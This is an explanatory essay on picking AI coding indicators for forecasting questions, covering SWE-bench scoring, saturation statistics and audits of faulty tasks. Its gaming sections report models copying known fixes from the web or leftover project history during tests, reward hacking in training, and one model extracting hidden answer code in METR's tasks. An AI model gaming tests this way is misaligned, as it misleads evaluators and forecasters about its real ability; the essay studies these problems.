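# Choosing AI coding indicators that resist saturation, gaming and drift

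## What a forecasting question asks of a coding indicator

Coding indicators are numbers that forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use to track how well AI systems write and repair software. Most are scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others come from company revenue or records of real software work. Forecasters follow coding because computers can check much of it automatically and because progress in it may bear on how soon AI systems can take over AI research. But the numbers often stop being useful before the date being forecast. Scores reach a ceiling and no longer separate good systems from better ones (saturation), they rise because developers aim at the test or the answers leak (gaming), or the test and its link to real work change over time (drift).

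Forecasters answer a forecasting question with a probability or a number, which someone can check on a set date. The question's resolution criteria are the written rules for that check. They specify which source counts, which results qualify and how to settle borderline cases. The outcome a forecaster cares about, called the target, is often too vague for such rules. For example, nobody publishes an agreed figure for the share of AI research that machines carry out. The question is therefore about an indicator, a quantity that stands in for the target and that people can look up on the set date. A forecast of the indicator is useful only to the extent that the indicator tracks the target.

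Forecasters of AI coding ability have moved from programming-contest ratings to repository tasks, in which a system must change the code of an existing software project (a repository holds a project's files and their history). The reason, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), is that contest-style problems call for a program written from scratch, while engineers work in large repositories, where they fix bugs, add features and reorganise old code.

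### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench is among the most popular benchmarks of this kind. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers kept only merged requests that resolved an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the merged change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

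In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, averaging 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the fix, averaging about 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a list of edits to the files. The human patches average about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The evaluators apply the model's patch and run two groups of tests that the model cannot see while it works. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks whether the patch has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

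OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good task and a bad one. In the good one, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. In the bad one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. A sensible fix would fail because the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is about to be removed, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model isn't shown.

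OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for such cases. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, the version most forecasting questions have used since.

A language model by itself only produces text. To open files, run commands and edit code, it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is the software around the model, with its tools, prompts, limits and access to files and the internet. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and a harness together. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one. Newer models still show gaps of several points. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*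 (2026), an outside tester's table, lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent and at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, although the Codex runs cost about half as much per task. For this reason, the benchmark's maintainers keep both a full leaderboard open to any system and a "bash only" comparison in which every model gets mini-SWE-agent and a bare command line.

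### The 2025 question on SWE-bench Verified

At the end of 2024, people were arguing over whether AI progress was hitting a wall. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a survey of predictions for the coming year. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* aimed "to track key markers of AI progress" and drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Under software engineering, it asked, "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?"

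Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gives the full rules. It is a copy of the question on a prediction market where traders bet on ranges of the score. Any AI system with any harness could count, provided it had no systematic unfair advantage over human engineers and its computing power cost no more than the wages of a human doing the same work to the same standard. The rules treated the common technique of letting a model make several attempts and using the hidden tests to pick the best as unfair. An engineer at work has no hidden tests to consult, so only a single attempt counted. If evidence showed that training on the tasks had substantially raised a score, the organisers would adjust or disqualify it. The figure AI Digest reported determined the result, and a score exactly on a boundary went to the higher range. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's creators,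 made the decisions. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the forecasters' leaderboard for that reason.

The rule on attempts excluded a prominent score while the survey was still open. OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 71.7%, far above the best qualifying score at the time, about 62%. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it because it was the best of five attempts. The score influenced forecasts anyway. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by the research group Epoch AI and the survey's organisers, lists 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after the announcement. It reports that the median forecast was 88% and that the question resolved at 80.9%.

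Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* covered the same benchmark and year-end but used a different criterion, the highest score in the AI companies' own press releases. This makes the question much simpler to resolve, but it means accepting whatever harness and number of attempts each company chose.

Epoch AI describes the survey as a way of tracking a worldview in which AI systems automate AI research and development and their capabilities then surge. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to that kind of work. SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix Python bugs, was one of several indicators of progress towards automating AI research. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of such a surge, used the benchmark in a similar way and predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best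 actual score at 74.5%.

### Four demands on an indicator

An indicator's score must first track the target, rising if AI systems come closer to automating research and staying roughly the same if they don't. SWE-bench Verified does this in part. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them within an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They think a saturated score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. That is useful to know, but it doesn't cover most research work. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, is much closer to the target, but Epoch AI cautions that doing well on it does not imply that AI systems could automate AI research, because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback.

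The indicator must also still have room to move when the question closes. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which would put the practical ceiling at 90% to 95%. A score of 80.9% left some room below that. One trader on Manifold had already worked out that, without such room, the bet comes down to whether 3% or 7% of the tasks are wrong, which is a fact about the benchmark, not about AI. By 1 September 2026, the three best models in Vals AI's table had scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The gap between first and third was four of the 500 tasks, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

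Those scores are above the ceiling implied by Brand and Denain's estimate. Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly, so the true ceiling may be higher. But a model can also pass a faulty test if it saw the answer in training, so an indicator must be hard to move by anything other than the ability it is meant to measure. Most of the 2025 rules served this purpose. They ruled out repeated attempts and lavish spending, and they covered leaked answers, at least where someone could show a leak. They did not restrict the harness, and the same trader thought a couple of months of engineering could bring the score to 75% without a new model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives exposure to the tasks during training as the reason the company stopped reporting the score after an audit.

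Finally, someone with no access to a developer's internal records must be able to establish the indicator's value, and a second such person should get the same number. This can be difficult even for a public benchmark, because reported scores can cover different sets of tasks. Another trader on Manifold complained that OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 484. A score of 80% on 477 tasks would be about 76% on all 500 if the model failed the rest. Scores can also differ because of the harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run in which the benchmark's own team gave every model the same harness. The top score was 76.8%, from Claude Opus 4.5, about four points below the figure that had settled the survey question some weeks earlier. Both numbers fall in Manifold's 75% to 85% range, so the bet would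 have paid out the same way. But survey respondents had to name a number, and four points is more than half the distance between the median forecast and the result.

The cost condition is even harder to check from outside. The organisers explained the calculation for the survey's 2026 edition in the rules for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. Suppose an AI system solves six tasks out of ten. Someone must estimate what a human would charge for each of the ten, add up the six lowest prices, and then add the sixth-lowest price again for each of the four failures. The AI system qualifies if it cost no more than that total. The procedure is sensible, but two careful people could easily disagree about the prices.

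### Where the demands conflict

Keeping an indicator's tasks secret protects them from leaks but makes the scores harder for outsiders to interpret. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified, inspect a task and rerun the tests. But this means its tasks are on the public internet, and OpenAI warned when it released the set that the internet text used to train models probably included them. Private tasks reduce that risk, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in the same survey. Epoch AI, which made it, keeps most of the problems unpublished. However, OpenAI commissioned the work, and Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. An outsider can look up OpenAI's score on FrontierMath but has little way to tell whether that access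 raised it.

Choosing tasks that can be scored cleanly weakens an indicator's link to the target. Jimenez and colleagues observe that a benchmark task has to be hard for a model and easy to verify, and real work is often hard to verify. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified removed tasks with vague descriptions, which made a failed test a more reliable sign that the model had failed but also excluded the vague requests that engineers normally handle. Brand and Denain accept this selection as necessary but call the result a somewhat biased subset of real coding.

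The choice of harness raises a similar difficulty. A common harness makes models comparable and stops developers from tuning the surrounding software to the test. But people at work use the best tools available, and Willison points out that a shared prompt leaves the quality of those tools unmeasured. If the forecast is about the automation of software work, the indicator should count a better harness as real progress, but the gain is noise if the forecast is about how fast the models themselves improve. The 2025 organisers allowed any harness and relied on the cost condition to keep it realistic.

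Renewing the tasks gives scores room to rise again, and fresh tasks are less likely to have leaked. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that others could keep adding issues from after a model's training date. But a forecasting question written in December has to specify a test that will still mean the same thing a year later. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks in the 2025 survey, Binksmith and colleagues tied the question to the original 40 tasks, whatever its makers changed afterwards. In the 2026 edition, the software-engineering question replaces SWE-bench Verified with the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and forecasters predict how quickly it doubles. The rules on Manifold let a new set of tasks replace the old one during the year if it is a clear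 successor of comparable difficulty. Lifland judges whether a set counts as a clear successor. One trader soon objected that METR's latest revision had raised the values for late 2025, so growth measured from them would look slower than it was.

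## Saturation: when scores stop telling systems apart

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much faster gains earlier. A slowdown like this can have several causes. The models may have mastered the tasks, leaving little room to improve. Some tasks may be faulty, so that even a perfect engineer would fail them. The score above which results reflect such faults more than ability is called the noise ceiling. The test may also have too few tasks to distinguish real differences in ability from chance. A forecaster needs to know which cause is at work, because mastery is evidence about AI progress, while the other two are limitations of the benchmark.

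*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark's accuracy saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable, whatever the reason. This can happen even at low scores. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench. The benchmark could not clearly show which company led that month, but the best score still had plenty of room to rise.

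### How large a gap a test can show

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a system that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range, 1.96 standard errors to each side, is about 76.5% to 83.5%.

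When two systems are compared, chance affects both scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Two systems near 80% must therefore differ by about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5) for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The six-point gain on SWE-bench Verified over six months barely exceeds this threshold. Detecting a one-point difference at the same level would take about 12,300 tasks.

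The same formula gives the gap needed for other scores and test sizes, in percentage points:

| Number of tasks | Scores near 50% | Scores near 80% | Scores near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The gap needed to tell two systems apart shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so do the differences between systems. (The formula is also only rough near 100% when the test is small.) In Vals AI's final table for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0% and Claude Fable 5 is seventh with 95.0%. At those scores, the gap would have to be about 2.4 points, so the table doesn't show that the first is better than the seventh.

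Treating two systems' results as independent usually overstates the gap needed to tell them apart, because systems that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which cancels the variation they share. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the gap needed at scores around 80% on 500 tasks falls from 5 points to about 3.5. Running each system several times and averaging the results reduces it further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the smallest detectable difference on a test of 164 questions at 2 to 4 points when researchers do both. But task-by-task comparison requires each system's result on every task, which leaderboards that publish only total scores don't provide.

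Related tasks make a benchmark score less precise. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and a model that is good at Django will do well on many of those tasks. The 500 tasks therefore provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave.

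These margins don't affect how a forecasting question resolves. If the question is which system has the highest score on 500 fixed tasks, 80.9% beats 80.7%. The margins matter when someone treats the result as evidence of ability. They also mean that once the leading labs are within a point of each other, a bet on which one will lead has close to even odds.

### OpenAI's two audits

A larger test would reduce chance variation, but it wouldn't fix faulty tasks. OpenAI suspected there were faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed. Its researchers ran the o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

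The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about how the fix was written. One task is to make the code-checking tool Pylint use Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. A SymPy task describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

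The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faults are most likely to turn up. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500, since the audit did not examine the other 362. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Brand and Denain's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty rested on a smaller check. They took 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40, judged 14 of those invalid, and extended that rate to the rest of the 85.

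OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it in September 2025 with tasks that could take a professional hours or days. The best model at the time, GPT-5, solved 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

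OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes two separate reviews of the benchmark. Both covered the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as possibly broken, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

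OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. The 80.3% score belonged to a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 58.6%, according to the news site Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The audit may still be right, but OpenAI's interest makes independent checks valuable.

### Checks by other researchers

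In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) of Purdue University used a different method to look for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, the method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

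Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had a language model loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they applied the same treatment to tasks that neither model had flagged, and only 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 best submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound because some of those patches may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

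Their study isn't completely independent of OpenAI. One of the two judging models is OpenAI's, and many of the known faulty tasks came from the screening OpenAI paid for in 2024. The benchmark's own maker provides a better check, since it has reason to defend its product. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the public tasks. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), including 89 that they removed. That percentage is twice OpenAI's figure, but the two numbers measure different things. About half of the 480 had problems in the grading software or the test environment, and many of the repairs were small.

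Together, the audits support OpenAI's main claim, though the exact share of broken tasks depends on what counts as broken. The problem also extends beyond these two benchmarks. *TestJack* (2026) reports that in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the instructions for 29 of the 113 tasks omit a requirement that most models then fail to meet.

### Scores above the noise ceiling

A model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, the highest possible score would seem to be about 70%, so the result needs explaining.

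Part of the answer is that some broken tasks are too easy. One SWE-bench Pro task asks for a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to repeat work. Dan and colleagues found that the tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Subtracting those from the 34.1% leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that should lower scores, which raises the ceiling to about 75%, still below 80.3%.

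A model can also pass strict tests by luck or good judgement. For example, it might name its function `get_annotation` because that is the obvious name. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the others. In a few cases, nearly every system made the same arbitrary choice as the project's maintainers.

The more worrying explanation is that the model has memorized the answer. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three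 reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. The same probing found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. But a model can also pass a strict test by looking up the published fix while the test is running.

Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, failing only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty, the model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Either the reviewers were too quick to call a task nearly impossible, or many of those passes came from something other than skill at fixing bugs. The total score doesn't show which explanation is right. When a score exceeds the estimated ceiling, forecasters therefore shouldn't extend the trend until someone has explained that score.

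Repairing the tasks is one way to find out. Dan and colleagues describe a task about listing the applications on a Mac, where the hidden test required a name without its ".app" ending but the instructions didn't say so. None of the systems they ran on the original version solved it, but all five they tried did once the instructions stated the requirement. The earlier failures came from the task, and memorization is a poor explanation for the later successes, since a model that had memorized the answer would probably have passed before. On the 642 tasks in the repaired set, the best system solved 99.4%, and at least one other leading system solved each of the four tasks it failed. This looks much more like mastery, but the original fixes were public before these models were trained, so memorization may still account for some of the passes on other tasks.

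*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful to forecasters. If a system is stuck at 80% on the full set but reaches 99% on the cleaner subset, faulty tasks are the likely reason for the plateau. If it is stuck at 80% on both, the tasks it fails are probably hard.

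### Is a saturated benchmark still useful?

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks people worry too much about saturation. On Epoch AI's podcast, he said that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". In his view, even a benchmark that systems solve completely on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite statement about what AI can do. If a team spends months building a hard test and a model then passes it, the team has learned something important.

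Nadgir and colleagues report that some facts become visible only as a benchmark saturates. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. Strong agents exposed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20 that weaker agents had not got far enough to reach. After the researchers corrected the tasks, the best agent solved all 39 and the next four each missed one. Agents with nearly equal scores still differed in how much they cost to run and how consistently they succeeded.

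I think Burnham is right about what we can learn from a saturated benchmark today, but a forecasting question has to measure something that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose we ask two people to predict the best score on the repaired SWE-bench Pro two years from now. One expects AI to take over AI research by then, and the other expects that to take decades. Both would answer between 99% and 100%, so the result couldn't be evidence for either view. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague, conceded on the same podcast that we would be in a much worse position if every benchmark were saturated, and that a team with the only unsaturated one would have something very valuable.

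Keeping only the hardest tasks restores some of the room for scores to differ. Dan and colleagues picked 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and scores on these range from 52.9% to 98.0%. This subset separates the leaders from weaker systems much more clearly than the full set does. But with so few tasks, two systems near 90% would have to differ by about 12 points to be told apart under the independence assumption, and the researchers say the subset can't rank the top four.

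A forecaster could also track price. In Vals AI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified at $0.10 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at $1.29. The cost of the cheapest system above 95% can keep falling long after the best score has stopped rising. That cost would be a reasonable indicator of how widely companies will use AI to fix bugs, but a much weaker indicator of when AI systems will be able to do research that even the best of them can't do yet.

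## Gaming: when scores rise without the ability

A benchmark that is far from saturated can still mislead. Gaming is any rise in an indicator that comes from effort aimed at the indicator, or from a leaked answer, without a matching rise in ability. This includes accidents as well as deceit, because both mislead a forecaster in the same way. Companies can also inflate revenue figures and counts of code, but the most detailed evidence concerns benchmarks.

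### Four routes to a higher score

One way scores can rise without ability is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on public code, which includes the fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. The study found a gap of 32% to 62.5% in models' performance between the problems most like their training data and those least like it. Some of that gap may not be due to contamination, since common kinds of problem are easier to learn. But Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now acknowledge memorization in notes beside the SWE-bench scores in their launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

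Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination in SWE-bench Pro by taking its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences. These licences require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms, which gives AI companies a reason to keep the code out of their training data. But a licence does not stop a system from finding the original fix during the test. The fix may be on the web, or in later project history that the test's builders failed to remove.

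This can happen without the developer intending it, either. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, a Poolside model gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. They examined the runs and found that it was copying fixes from leftover project history, which helped it pass the tests and earn the training reward.

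A developer can also train a model on tasks in the test's format. Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?* that SWE-bench's format of a repository, an issue and hidden tests is now common in training too. Training on such tasks makes a model better at fixing bugs, but it can also teach habits that help only with an automatic grader. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several, including writing code that works only for the examples in the visible tests and choosing a patch by reasoning about how the grader works. A developer may train a model this way simply to make it better at coding, without thinking of the benchmark.

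Finally, whoever reports a score chooses the harness, the number of attempts and which results to publish. A system that solves a task half the time on a single attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.5⁵), so counting the best of five attempts can nearly double a score. Even careful, honest testers have to make such choices. When Dan and colleagues compared harnesses, they repeated any run that had timed out or crashed without passing and counted the second result, which can raise a score but never lower it.

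The harness can matter just as much. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, measured GPT-5.4 mini at 38.3% with a bare command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had reported 54.4%. Companies also choose which results to publish. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks.

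### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which an indicator can diverge from its target.

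In the regressional variant, the indicator equals the target plus random error, so picking the highest value also selects for luck. Suppose ten systems can each solve 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, and each takes a 500-task test. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The top score will therefore average almost 83%, although no system is better than the others and nobody has cheated. The same upward bias affects any question that is answered with "the best score".

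In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at very high ones. When the best systems scored 20% or 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a higher score usually meant better bug fixing. Near the top of the scale, many of the unsolved tasks have faulty tests, and a higher score may mean only that a model remembers more of the original fixes.

In the causal variant, acting on the indicator changes its connection to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which makes their results on one test a weaker guide to their results on another. Similarly, a company that trains its model on SWE-bench-style tasks may raise the model's score much more than its usefulness to engineers.

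In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims responds to the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In coding, a company that knows customers compare SWE-bench scores may report the score from whichever harness gives the highest one.

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what Goodhart meant. The second objection matters for forecasting because anyone can estimate the effect of luck in advance from the size of the test, while the effect of deliberate pressure is much harder to predict. That effect depends on what people stand to gain and how good the systems are at finding shortcuts.

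### Cursor's study of retrieved fixes

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published an attempt to measure how much of a score comes from answers found during the test. Jain describes the method in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. "Reward hacking" means earning the reward in training, or the score in a test, without doing the intended task. Cursor had a language model read the full transcripts of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditing model also saw the task, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and took it from leftover project history in 9%.

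Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages, and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. If every run that retrieved a fix had depended on it, the score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar in a frontier model that had copied fixes on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14-point drop Cursor found.

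Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But it also reports that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The 63% depends on the auditing model's judgement, although the scores before and after the leaks were closed do not. Some of the copies Cursor used were out of date, and SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from theirs.

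The finding about Opus 4.6 is less secure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the same model fell from 57.45% to 50.58% on SWE-bench Pro when the researchers removed only the project history. GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 points, and several other models hardly changed. Instructions may explain part of the disagreement. In the same study, a small Qwen model told to inspect the project history scored 17 points higher than it did with the history removed. Jain also notes that models tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

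### The effect on a trend line

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, and published scores for more models:

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Closed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
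| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the open environment but only 6.0 in the closed one, so closing the leaks removed about 60% of the apparent progress. A forecaster who assumed that each score would rise by the same amount again would predict an impossible 106% in the open environment and 88% in the closed one.

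The 60% is probably an overestimate, since blocking the web also removes documentation that an engineer could properly consult. If Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved fixes too, as the conflicting result on SWE-bench Pro suggests, the earlier scores were also inflated and less of the gain is false. A steady rate of gaming would raise every score by a similar amount and leave the slope roughly right, but gaming that grows from one model to the next would distort a forecast. The three Opus models show that growth here, while the two GPT models don't.

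Gaming can also change the order of companies' models in a ranking, because some gain more from it than others. Composer 2.5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 in the open environment and behind it in the closed one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its ranking of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied fixes. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code at 73. Claude Code with another Anthropic model, Fable 5, came first with 77. SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests may account for some of that change, but the outcome of a bet on whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 ranked higher would have depended on the date of the switch.

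### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for counting suspicious runs sometimes matters more than anything else about the measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to do better without solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

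METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures. By that rule, it estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would complete half of tasks that take a skilled human about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rises to over 270 hours if cheating runs count as successes, and to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR excludes them.

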